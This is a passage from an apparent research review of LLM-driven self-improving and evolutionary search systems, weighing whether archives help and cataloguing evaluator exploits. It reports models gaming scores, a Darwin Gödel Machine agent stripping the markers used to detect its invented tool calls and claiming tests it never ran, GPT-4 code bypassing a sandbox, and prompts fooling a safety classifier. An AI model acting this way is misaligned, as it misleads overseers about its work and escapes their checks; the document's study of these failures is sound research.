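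Over 145 eligible modifications, that number was 16.4, but the children repaired the failure shown in 12 cases. They solved 8.3% of the failures shown and 11.6% of the others, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). In the main SWE-bench run, none of the 23 eligible children solved the task that had prompted the edit.

An ordinary significance test is awkward here, since each result influences which parents the search picks later. He instead uses a statistic that works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets before each modification that the child will repair the failure shown. The result multiplies the stake by

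1 + λ(y − q),

where y is 1 if the child repaired that failure and 0 if not, q is the share of all the parent's tested failures that the child repaired, and λ is the size of the bet. If the choice of failure has no effect, the stake stays the same on average, whatever happened in earlier rounds. A final stake of 20 would count as evidence at the 5% level. Averaged over 20 bet sizes, the stake ended at 0.15.

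A separate calculation suggests that the data were sufficient to detect a large effect but could have missed a modest one. If edits had repaired the failure shown 10 percentage points more often than chance, roughly double the usual rate, the probability of detecting the effect would have been 96%. For a 6-point effect, it would have been 72%.

The proposals look general. Early in the main SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three failures from two projects by suggesting each time that the editor be able to change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Across the SWE-bench runs, edits that started from a failure raised the score by an average of 0.33 points, about the same as the 0.34 points for edits that started from a goal written by the designers.

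The edits can still be useful. Better file editing helps with almost every task, so it fixes the failure shown to o1 about as often as it fixes other failures, and the test therefore doesn't count it as targeted. o1 may also have read the failures correctly, because an edit can remove a real fault and still leave the task unsolved for another reason.

An edit can also fix the failure it targets but lower the overall score. In one of He's own experiments, a small model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote its instructions after being given a question it had failed and the correct answer. The new instructions fixed that question in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But overall scores fell by an average of 19.0 points, largely because many of the rewrites also changed the rules for the length and format of answers. When the original instructions contained planted errors that caused many failures,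 edits of the same kind raised scores by 5.4 points. Targeted edits seem to help mainly when the fault behind one failure also causes many others.

### Selection among edits that help and harm equally

In the main SWE-bench run, the average edit raised the score by 1.1 points. With 39 edits and a standard deviation of 7.2 points, that average is within one standard error of zero. Of the 58 tasks that a typical child and its parent both attempted, the child solved about seven that the parent had failed and failed about six that the parent had solved. The average change was −0.7 points with the fixed editor and +0.1 without the archive.

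A search can still make progress with such edits if their effects vary enough. He estimates that, after allowing for noise in the tests, the true effects in the main run had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. If they follow a bell curve around zero, about one edit in six raises the score by at least 6.4 points. Five gains of that size in one lineage would take an agent from 20% to 52%, if the search keeps returning to the children that did well.

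To check whether this is enough, He simulated each run 2,000 times. The simulations set the average benefit of an edit to zero but kept the measured spread of effects and share of working children, as well as the original rules for choosing parents.

| Run | Median best score in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations | Observed best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.65 | 0.50 |
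| Fixed editor | 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.59 | 0.39 |
| No archive | 0.24 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.23 |

The first row is the most informative. An agent in the simulation is essentially just a score, so a weak agent has no hidden potential and there are no stepping stones in Lehman and Stanley's sense. The simulated search still reaches 0.51, which means that neither directed editing nor diversity is needed to explain the rise to 50.0%.

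They may still have contributed. The simulation's settings come from the same runs it reproduces, so the close match shows only that selection could have produced the scores. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because he attributes all the variation in the no-archive run to noise and gives its simulated edits no real effect, so the score could hardly rise. The comparison therefore does not explain why edits in that run changed so little. The simulation also omits greedy search, which would have shown how much that rule could raise the score with the same supply of edits.

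The greedy version's 39.7% lies inside the simulated range for the full system. That range is wide enough that, under these assumptions, two runs of the same method could easily differ by ten points. The three real Polyglot runs varied less, and the greedy result of 30.0% lies well outside their spread, although three runs give only a rough estimate of it.

He also looked at what self-editing adds. Better agents did not write better edits, as the change in score from parent to child showed no sign of growing with the parent's quality. But self-editing produced more working children than a fixed editor did, and its lead grew over time. On SWE-bench, the share of attempts that produced a working child rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second with self-editing, while it fell from 42% to 23% with the fixed editor. On Polyglot, the share was 75% with self-editing and 23%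 with the fixed editor. Self-editing may therefore help mostly by giving selection more working children to choose from. That benefit is limited, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

### A search without benchmark scores

If edits don't improve an agent on average, a search that uses no scores shouldn't improve it either. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, preprint, September 2026) tested such a search with newer models, using no benchmark tasks or results. The initial agent is adapted from the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It reads records of earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, the tool calls and anything that went wrong, and then revises its own code. The revised agent runs the next session. Two lineages run in parallel for ten generations and read each other's records. One is instructed to add missing capabilities, and the other to get better at changing its approach when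 a plan fails.

The comparison includes two searches that do use scores, each with ten revisions and ten SWE-bench tasks for testing. Linear search always edits the latest agent, while archive search alternates between editing a random earlier agent and editing the best scorer. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, excluding the ten used for testing.

| Method | GPT-5.6: Verified | GPT-5.6: Multilingual | DeepSeek V4: Verified | DeepSeek V4: Multilingual |
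|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 76.4 | 53.3 | 81.8 | 68.3 |
| Linear search | 77.3 | 60.0 | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| Archive search | 76.4 | 56.7 | 86.4 | 70.0 |
| SelfSearch, capability lineage | 78.2 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 66.7 |
| SelfSearch, adaptive lineage | 75.5 | 58.3 | 87.3 | 73.3 |

Linear search beat archive search in three of the four columns, by one or two tasks each time, and archive search won the fourth by five tasks. These results are not evidence for either method. The archive also had little information for distinguishing between agents, because a single task moved an agent's score by ten points.

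The two SelfSearch lineages together cost less than either rival ($4.03 against $7.90 and $8.59 with the DeepSeek models), though Yang and colleagues did not match the budgets. Averaged over the two lineages, success rose in all six combinations of model family and benchmark. The largest gain for a single agent was from 43.8% to 55.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. If the unselected edits had no average benefit, they should have lowered scores about as often as they raised them, so they probably helped on average.

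The record of changes supports this. By the third generation, both GPT lineages had added exact-text replacement and viewing by line range, the same two changes that the Darwin Gödel Machine had made to its editing tool. Later changes dealt with problems that agents had met while editing, such as a search tool that cut off the text it was meant to find. The 2025 experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, to write the edits, and selection may contribute less when the models are better.

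The evidence is limited, however. Yang and colleagues ran one search per model family, and one of the two GPT lineages made no progress on SWE-bench Verified. They had also refined their prompts in pilot searches, but did not test the pilot agents on benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the session records or keeping the editor fixed reduced the number of successes by four to seven in 240 attempts. Such small differences could disappear in a second search.

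### Simple baselines at equal cost

Archives in program search face a similar challenge. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two methods that don't use scores until the end. Random sampling generates many separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, puts a random selection of the programs that ran into the next prompt, and repeats this for a few rounds.

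They tried random sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem and the same minimal prompts. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and many of the differences are tiny. In packing 26 circles, for example, it reached 2.63598 and sequential sampling reached 2.63590. The results do not show that ShinkaEvolve is worse, but anyone who credits its islands and parent selection with the records needs to provide evidence for that.

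Sequential sampling still retains diversity, though, because it draws on varied earlier programs without selecting them by score. On these problems, carefully weighting the parents added little beyond showing the model its earlier work.

The prompt and the formulation of the problem, both chosen by people, mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known circle packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and all the methods tested had improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large.

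The natural alternative to evolving an agent harness is to spend the same computation on trying each task several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models and a budget of five rounds. When no test results were available, the initial harness averaged 68.2%, an evolved harness averaged 67.4%, and letting the model choose among five separate attempts averaged 72.3%.

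With test results, the evolved harness scored 69.7% on a single attempt, about two points above the initial one. Five plain attempts, with the tests picking out a correct answer, scored 82.0%. The two scores are not fully comparable, because a person with a new task usually has no such tests, whereas a better harness would still help without them. But the evolved harness was hardly better than the initial one, and even when Wang, Zhu and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of its five attempts succeeded, harness evolution reached only 79.0%.

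An evolved harness can also make extra attempts at each task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's later agents retry after an empty patch and choose among several candidate solutions, so part of their improvement may come from using more computation per task. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gain from an evolved harness into overfitting, extra computation per task, and a remainder, which is an upper bound on general improvement. In many of the settings it examined, overfitting or extra computation explained a large share of the gain.

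Both papers are about whether evolved harnesses are better at all, and the method that Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested does not select parents from a varied set. However, if the overall improvement is small, the archive's contribution to it cannot be large.

Results were different on long games. With equal budgets, harness evolution beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, and by 11% on another set of games. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that such games leave more room for improvement and give more detailed feedback. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) also reports large gains on text-based games, such as a rise from 42.0% to 81.3% on BabyAI. Zhou's system follows a single lineage so that the source of a gain is easier to trace, but it stores earlier versions and can return to any of them. This history was of some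 use even in a short search. On one game, the fourth of five iterations produced the best version and the fifth made it worse.

### The case for the archive

A fair objection is that most of these tests are too short. Searching with an archive means spending effort on weak candidates early to find better ones later, so a test that stops after ten revisions includes that early effort but misses most of the possible benefit. The methods compared with SelfSearch made ten revisions, and the harness comparison allowed five rounds. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, the second dip in the winning lineage came at iteration 56 of 80.

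Zhang and colleagues also point out that many of the paths to useful changes in that run passed through lower-scoring agents. An archive also lets a search try the same idea more than once. Several branches of their search attempted finer-grained file editing, with very different results depending on how they implemented it. A greedy search may keep the first version that scores well and never try a better one.

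The strongest evidence that diversity helps still comes from problems with known dead ends, such as Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, where novelty search's lead was far too large to be noise. It is unclear whether the search for better coding agents has comparable dead ends, since a language model may get past some of them in a single edit.

Repeating greedy and archive runs of equal length and cost, and scoring them on held-out tasks, would greatly help to show how much of the gain comes from the archive. SWE-bench runs are expensive, which helps explain why this comparison is missing there. On Polyglot, a run of the group-evolving agents cost roughly $1,500, so five runs of each kind would cost about $15,000 at that price.

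## Evaluators exploited in 2024 and 2025

Comparing an archive with a greedy search only makes sense if a higher score means a better candidate, and that assumption failed in evolutionary searches long before language models. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from 2002, when Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, without the capacitors that normally set its frequency. The score rewarded any output at all, a frequency near 25,000 cycles per second, and steadiness. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna for signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds in which the evaluator sampled the output. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), an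 earlier collection of such cases, describes how Wilke and colleagues tried to keep self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test.

The circuit clearly did not mean to cheat, but it is harder to tell whether a language model does. The loopholes also differ, because a language model can write comments, prompts and log formats that affect its score.

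### STOP: an accuracy of over 1,000%

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rewrite an "improver", a program that prompts GPT-4 for several new versions of a solution, scores them and returns the best. STOP applies the improver to its own code for a few rounds and scores each new improver by the quality of the solutions it produces. It keeps one improver at a time and has no archive.

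The main test problem was learning parity with noise. A solution received ten-bit strings with labels showing whether a hidden subset of the bits contained an odd number of ones, but some labels were wrong. It had to predict the correct labels of 20 new strings. The evaluator compared the predictions with the correct labels, counted the matches and divided by the number of strings.

Some of the rewritten code returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. The evaluator did not stop with an error, but reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. Zelikman and colleagues do not specify the shape, but a column in place of a row would explain the figure. NumPy, the Python library that did the comparison, matches every entry of a column against every entry of a row. That makes 400 comparisons instead of 20, and the evaluator still divides by 20. Suppose that 12 of the correct labels are 1 and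 eight are 0:

| Predictions | Score as a row | Score as a column |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 correct | 100% | 1,040% |
| Always 1 | 60% | 1,200% |
| Always 0 | 40% | 800% |

So the error could rank programs in the wrong order as well as inflate their scores. In this example, a program that always answers 1 scores higher than one that gets every label right, and a search that selected programs by this score would move away from those that do the task correctly.

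An accuracy above 100% is impossible, so this fault was easy to recognise. If the evaluator had capped scores at 100%, all three programs in the column case would have looked perfect. The scoring code in the paper's appendix flattens both arrays before it compares them, which removes the problem.

Zelikman and colleagues also limited how often an improver could call the model and the evaluator, but did not strictly enforce these limits. Most of the first programs kept to them anyway. However, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the search selected them. The limits were written in the improver's code, which was a poor place for them because the search was rewriting that code. Revised improvers often left them out, supposedly for simplification.

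### ACES: puzzles with false descriptions

*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system with an archive modelled on MAP-Elites. Its candidates are programming puzzles, and the aim is a varied collection of difficult ones. Each puzzle is a short Python function that checks an answer, and solving it means writing a program whose answer passes the check.

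ACES measures a puzzle's difficulty as the percentage of a language model's 50 attempts that fail, and it discards puzzles that the model never solves. For variety, the archive has a cell for each combination of programming skills from a list of 20, such as recursion and hashing. In each round, ACES picks a target combination and prompts a language model, with three puzzles from nearby cells as examples, to write a harder puzzle that needs the target skills. A second model call, the labeler, then decides which skills the new puzzle actually needs, and this determines its cell.

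In preliminary experiments, the model that generated a puzzle also described it. When the prompt specified a particular combination of skills, the model wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in the descriptions, whether or not the puzzles needed them. The labeler relied on these descriptions and assigned the puzzles to rare cells. Because those cells had few other puzzles, the search used the mislabeled ones as examples too often, and the misleading descriptions spread to later generations. Dharna and colleagues report that this happened in a run that started with only three puzzles, and that most of the archive's cells filled up, which meant the search was doing very well by the archive's own measure.

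The same rule that protects stepping stones helped keep these puzzles in the archive. Like the parcel depot's lookup program, an easy puzzle with a false label can stay because its cell was empty. ACES measured difficulty by running code, but even an accurate score could leave the puzzle in place because the cell held no harder puzzle to replace it.

Pourcel and colleagues changed the procedure so that a separate model call writes the description from the puzzle and a working solution, without reference to the requested skills. The labeler then reads this description along with the code. They say this mitigates the problem, and warn that any score or label from a language model can be hacked in the same way.

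They also tested the labeler on 60 puzzles that they had tagged themselves. 71% of its tags were correct, and it found 75% of the skills it should have found. They then measured variety with text embeddings that the search had not used, and ACES still produced more varied puzzles than the earlier methods. This second check is more convincing, because putting a puzzle in the wrong cell does not increase the variety it measures. Within the search, the labels were still a form of self-evaluation, since the same model, Llama 3 70B, wrote, solved, described and labeled the puzzles.

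The difficulty score also had a loophole, because a puzzle could ignore the answer and accept it at random one time in 50. Such a puzzle would have about a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, which is enough to stay in the archive. With exactly one success, its difficulty would be 98 out of 100. Pourcel and colleagues considered this possibility but did not see it happen.

### Rainbow Teaming: prompts that fooled the classifier

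*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applies MAP-Elites to red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. It aims to collect many kinds of prompts that lead a target language model to give unsafe answers. The archive's features include risk category and attack style. In each round, the method takes a stored prompt, picks the features a new prompt should have, and alters the stored one to match, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains.

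In the first version, the evaluator was a classifier, and the score was the probability it assigned to the target model's answer being unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the search found prompts that fooled the classifier as well as the target. These prompts were so unlike either model's training data that the classifier rated safe answers as unsafe. The search then favoured them, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work as attacks.

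This wasted space in the grid as well as effort. Each cell stores one prompt, so the size of the grid limits how many prompts a run can deliver, as *Rainbow Teaming* acknowledges. A useless prompt that scores 0.99 keeps a working prompt that scores 0.9 out of its cell.

A classifier can be accurate on ordinary text and still be a bad target for a search. Suppose it wrongly gives very high scores to one safe answer in a thousand. Someone using it to sort a day's conversations may hardly notice, but a search that tries 10,000 prompts will find about ten of these errors by chance alone and keep them because they score so well. Rainbow Teaming was especially exposed because its mutations were meant to produce text that confuses a language model, and its evaluator was itself a learned model of text.

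The team replaced the classifier with a judge that compares answers instead of scoring each one, and Samvelyan says this was more resistant to the problem. One likely reason is that comparisons leave no inflated scores in the archive, so a prompt stored because of an error has to win again whenever a new prompt competes for its cell. However, the judge is still a model reading text that the search has influenced, so a prompt that reliably confuses it could keep winning.

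### The AI CUDA Engineer: speed without the work

Sakana AI introduced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. It uses language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia graphics processors. Each kernel should do the same calculation as an existing operation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but faster. The evaluator checks that the kernel's output is correct, then measures its speed.

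Some of the speedups that the company announced came from a fault in the evaluation. A gap in the correctness check does a lot of damage with a score like this. There is a limit to how fast a kernel can do the whole calculation, but a kernel that skips most of the work can be many times faster. If both pass the check, the search will select the one that skips the work.

The company's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), shows how large the false gains can be. It includes examples of kernels that exploit loopholes in KernelBench, a public benchmark for this task, and pass its checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Even one such kernel can distort a summary. If nine honest kernels run 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch and a tenth has a false speedup of 100, the average speedup is 11.1, while the median is still 1.2. (These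 figures are invented.)

To close the gaps, the paper introduces a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. It can test the forward pass, in which a neural network computes its output, and also the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the network during training. The paper also reports that its search finds better speedups with more tries. More tries also give the search more chances to find a gap in the checks.

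*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) still uses the kernels from the original project as a point of comparison. It describes the public archive as containing about 30,000 kernels. Before comparing its own results with the archive on 59 problems, it reviews the code of the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each problem. It rejects any kernel that games the test or only uses PyTorch and moves on to the next fastest, until one passes or none are left. Exploits that produce the largest speedups come first when kernels are sorted by speed, so anyone who took the fastest kernel for each problem without reviewing it would be likely to pick them up.

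### The Darwin Gödel Machine and the missing markers

Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed account of an exploit from this period, including the code change itself. They were trying to fix a fault in their coding agents, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model's input became very long, it tended to write out a tool call and its result as plain text instead of calling the tool. In one log, the model reported that it had run six tests on part of Django and that all had passed in 0.001 seconds. It also explained what each test had verified, but it had not run any of them. Sakana AI points out that such a log becomes part of the model's later input, so the model then treated its changes as tested.

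Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to reduce this invented tool use. The search worked as in the main experiment, except for the number of test tasks and the scoring. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, because the researchers thought an agent that invented tool use in one task would probably do so in others. For each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log without invented tool use. Only then could it earn up to another point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score, from 0 to 2, was the average over the three tasks.

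Whenever a tool really ran, the agent's code wrote special markers into the log next to the tool's name, input and result. The evaluator detected invented tool calls by looking for these markers in text the model had written itself. If the agent's code stopped writing the markers, the model would have none to imitate, so its invented calls would probably not contain them and the evaluator would miss those calls.

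The researchers instructed the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from them during self-modification. They had found that agents hacked the objective more often when these functions were visible, although they give no counts.

The search ran for 150 iterations and produced two notable agents. Node 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67, which is consistent with full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had first improved tool-use logging so the agent could tell when a call was invented. The search then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the output when no tool had run.

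Zhang and colleagues consider node 96 a partial solution without hacking. That seems reasonable, because deleting a false test report prevents the model from relying on it later. But deletion also removes the text that the evaluator inspects, and it does not make the agent run the missing tests. Only the second point, awarded for actually using tools, distinguishes an agent that runs the tests from one that just deletes false reports.

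Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second replaced the marked log entries with a record called "tool_invocation", which held the same name, input and result, and made a similar change to the entry for the model's response to the tool. The log still contained all the information about real tool calls, but the markers were gone. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agent had not solved the underlying problem.

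An accuracy of over 1,000% is a sign that something is wrong, but a real solution would also have scored 2.0. Someone who looked only at the scores would have chosen node 114 over node 96. The researchers found the hack because the archive records every code change. This worked well for a short edit to one file, but a person had to read the edit and understand what the markers were for.

The precautions hid the checking functions from the agents, but the code that wrote the markers was in coding_agent.py, which the agents could edit. The score therefore depended on code that the agents could change. Recording tool calls outside the agent's code, for example in the surrounding container, would have prevented this hack. Zhang and colleagues do not report a rerun with that change.

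### Intent or selection

Sakana AI describes the edit as "sabotaging" the detection function, which suggests that the edit was deliberate. The published code does not show whether it was. A comment describes the new code as using a structured format instead of text markers. A programmer tidying up a log might write the same comment, but it could also be a harmless-looking description of a deliberate change.

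Selection alone could explain why the edit scored highest. The search tried up to 150 modifications, and some, including those in node 96's lineage, were meant to change how agents logged tool use. If one happened to drop the markers, the evaluator would give it a high score whatever the reason for the change. The evolved radio reached its near-perfect score in the same way, without a language model.

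An experiment by Zelikman and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often a model breaks such a rule when there is nothing to gain. They had GPT-4 write 10,000 separate revisions of an improver that ran code inside a sandbox, a restricted environment. Without running or scoring the revisions, they searched them for code that appeared to bypass the sandbox and found it in 0.42%. When they added a comment warning the model not to change the sandbox setting, the rate was 0.46%, which is not a significant difference.

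If marker removal were equally rare, a search with 150 modifications would have a 47% chance of producing at least one case. The true rate could be very different, since the model, task and code all differed. But even if a model rarely breaks its instructions, one lapse that scores well is enough for the search to exploit the evaluator.

There is also some evidence that the models did not find these edits only by chance. The explicit instruction to leave the markers alone may have led the agents to infer that the markers affected the score. The models also hacked more often when the checking functions were visible, which suggests that they used what they knew about the evaluator. Using that knowledge does not require an intention to deceive, because a model that reads a checking function and has to raise the score may treat the function as a specification and write code that satisfies it.

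Reading more of the logs could help determine whether the markers were removed deliberately. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each modification starts from a written proposal, which the parent agent carries out. If the proposal for node 114 was only to tidy the logs, the loss of the markers was probably a side effect. Discussion of how to avoid detection, in either the proposal or the coding agent's own reasoning, would be strong evidence of a deliberate hack. It would also help to count how many other modifications removed markers, including those in agents that scored badly or failed to run, because we can't tell from the winner alone whether such edits were common.

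However, Dharna and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, so a log that shows no plan to cheat would not prove that the edit was innocent. Zelikman and colleagues read the plans behind the sandbox changes and found nothing openly malicious. In the comments that mentioned removing the sandbox, the stated reason was efficiency or something similar. They add that a model's "intent" is ill-defined anyway.

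A controlled experiment would be more informative than the logs of a single run. Researchers could start many runs from the same parent agent and tell the model in only half of them that the markers are used to detect invented tool calls. If the model removed the markers more often when told this, the information would be affecting its edits, whatever reasons it gave. Comparing a weaker model with a stronger one would not be enough, because two models can behave differently even when neither is rewarded for cheating. In the sandbox experiment, where bypassing the restriction had no benefit, GPT-3.5 did so in 0.12% of cases, less than a third of GPT-4's rate.

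## How one exploit spreads through an archive: cases and arithmetic from 2026

An exploit in the archive does little harm unless the search uses it as a parent. Its children start from its code and usually keep the exploit, so it does much more harm if the search keeps choosing it. Several reports from 2026 describe searches misled by exploits, and we can use the formulas for choosing parents to estimate roughly how fast an exploit can take over.

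### Exploits in program search

Reward hacking is a frequent problem in ordinary use of AlphaEvolve, according to a May 2026 study by people who work on the system. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 academic mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. One mathematician reported that a program had defined its own type of list and changed the meaning of its length, which takes only a few lines of Python. If an evaluator counts the points in a geometric construction by checking the length of a list, an ordinary list of 500 points gives 500, but the new type gives whatever number its code specifies.

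AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, so the program had not rewritten it. But if the evaluator used this list's length method to count the points, it ran the candidate's code. Copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them would prevent this exploit.

Bäuerle and colleagues give no rate for such exploits, and their evidence comes mostly from interviews and messages. It shows that users often mistook exploits for progress. One user said the system was often cheating when they thought it was doing well. Many users first ran a short experiment to see what would go wrong, then restarted with a modified version.

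AlphaEvolve also exploited a gap in the scoring of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that early runs sometimes favoured prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The metric counted a missing response as a successful attack. The team changed the metric to count missing responses as failures, which reduced the problem.

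The fullest account, *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, August 2026), includes the faulty code and corrected scores. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache. For a long prompt, this cache can take up as much memory as the model itself, so an eviction policy discards the entries that seem least important. The team searched for better policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. They scored each policy by a model's accuracy on RULER, a set of tasks with long texts, after the policy had discarded most of the cache.

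Two of four runs produced policies that discarded no tokens, at a setting where they should have discarded 88%. These policies scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, compared with 95.7 for the model without compression. The correct code sorts the token positions so that the k most important come last, then returns only those k. An edit by the language model had removed the last step, so the policy returned every position, and the evaluator did not check how many it received.

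With the exploit, both policies had the same score. Once the researchers restored the missing step, one scored 68.2, close to the 70.6 reached by the best existing methods they tested, and the other scored 27.0, far worse than most existing methods. So an exploit can also stop a search from improving how well a program does its real work. If a policy keeps every token, its method of ranking them no longer affects the score, so selection does not favor better ranking methods.

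A longer run, with 1,500 iterations and 12 islands, did not retain its best honest policy. That policy, the run's best at iteration 1073, combined the same three signals as the best policy from the rest of the project and scored 90.7, compared with about 91.2 for the other. At iteration 1264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. This program had dropped the same step as before, this time from a function that the starting file marked as off limits. OpenEvolve's prompt did not mention the markers, and the code that applied edits did not enforce them. The researchers still reported the honest policy as the run's result.

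The exploit came from a separate lineage on another island, so this run shows displacement rather than inheritance. The run was the only one of three planned to finish.

### How an inflated score wins parent selection

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single exploit with an inflated score could dominate parent selection and spread through the population until further search is almost meaningless. The cases above do not measure such a spread, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection formula gives an idea of its speed. The formula gives each agent the weight

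w = σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c),

which rises with the agent's score s and falls with its number of working children c.

Take an invented archive of ten agents without children. Nine are honest and score 0.3, and one exploits the evaluator and scores 1.0. Each honest agent has a weight of 0.119, which makes 1.073 for all nine. The exploiting agent has a weight of 0.993, so the search picks it 48% of the time. Suppose it then has four children, all of which inherit the exploit and score 1.0:

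| Children with the exploit | Weight of the exploiting family | Weight of the honest agents | Chance that the next parent has the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 1.073 | 48% |
| 1 | 1.490 | 1.073 | 58% |
| 2 | 2.318 | 1.073 | 68% |
| 3 | 3.228 | 1.073 | 75% |
| 4 | 4.172 | 1.073 | 80% |

After four children, the original exploiting agent has only a fifth of its former weight. But each child starts with c = 0, so it has the full weight of 0.993. Even the first child adds twice as much weight to the family as its parent loses. An honest family's total weight also grows when it has children, but each member has only about an eighth of the weight of its exploiting counterpart.

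The 80% depends on some simplifications. It would be 74% if each exploiting agent were the child of the previous one, 76% if the honest agents had also had four children that scored 0.3, and 62% if only two of the four children kept the exploit and the other two scored 0.3. In all three cases, honest lineages still lose most of their turns.

Higher scores among the honest agents would make a much bigger difference. If all nine scored 0.8, the exploit would start with a 10% chance of being chosen as a parent, hardly more than an equal share, because σ is almost flat at high scores. After four children, its family would make up 36% of the archive and provide 33% of the parents. The formula's fixed midpoint of 0.5 makes it poor at separating good agents from very good ones, but in this case that would limit the exploit's spread.

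The version in *Hyperagents* lacks this protection because its midpoint is the average of the three best scores. With nine honest agents at 0.3, the exploit would start with 55% of the turns. Once three agents had the exploit, the midpoint would rise to 1.0 and the honest agents' weights would fall almost to zero. After four exploiting children, the honest agents together would get about one turn in 250.

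A greedy search would do no better, since it would choose the exploiting agent every time. An archive that never deletes agents still holds the nine without the exploit. If someone notices the exploit and removes the family that has it, the search can continue from those nine.

But many archives have a size limit. In the experiments of Ishibashi and colleagues, each island holds at most five programs. The search draws the parent from the top 20% by score with probability 0.7, and otherwise from the rest. On a full island, the top 20% is a single program, so an exploit in first place would be the parent of 70% of that island's new programs. The five islands form a ring, and after every 50 programs each island copies its best program to its neighbours, so an exploit could reach all five in two exchanges.

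Their results nevertheless suggest that a search can find good solutions even when exploits aren't removed. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square, where good solutions score about 2.636. In runs that did nothing to remove exploits, programs written by gpt-5.2-codex got scores above ten billion, but the best valid packing scored 2.63599, the same as the best from runs that filtered exploits out. The exploits may have come too late to matter, because the model needed only about a tenth of its budget to match AlphaEvolve's result on this problem. On a harder problem, where good solutions take many generations to find, an exploit would have more time to crowd out the lineages that lead to them.

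### Grids slow the spread

MAP-Elites picks parents from all filled cells with equal probability, so a high score lets a program keep its cell but does not make it a parent more often. If an exploit holds one of ten filled cells, it is the parent 10% of the time, whether it scores 0.5 or 1.0. If four of its children land in the same cell, that cell is still picked 10% of the time, because it holds only one program.

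The exploit spreads to more of the grid only if its children reach other cells, as the falsely described puzzles in ACES did. This can also happen with accurate labels. Suppose the depot's program with the stored answers gains 15 postcode rules that never run. It now belongs in the cell for programs with 10 to 29 rules, where it replaces the legitimate program that scored 74. The label is accurate because the program contains those rules, but the added rules don't affect how it sorts parcels.

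OpenEvolve's grid is vulnerable to the same trick because it sorts programs by code length and embedding differences, and padding can change both. A small exploit can also do damage without padding. Dropping one step from a cache policy hardly changes its length or embedding, so the child program probably falls in its parent's cell and replaces the version without the exploit.

Even so, the exploit would spread more slowly. If every child of an exploiting program kept the exploit and landed at random in one of the other nine filled cells, exploits would hold eight of the ten cells after about 35 rounds on average. In the ten-agent archive above, the exploiting agent would have four descendants after about seven rounds. But once an exploit with a perfect score takes a cell, legitimate programs can't replace it until someone corrects the evaluator.

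### Lucky scores and exploits

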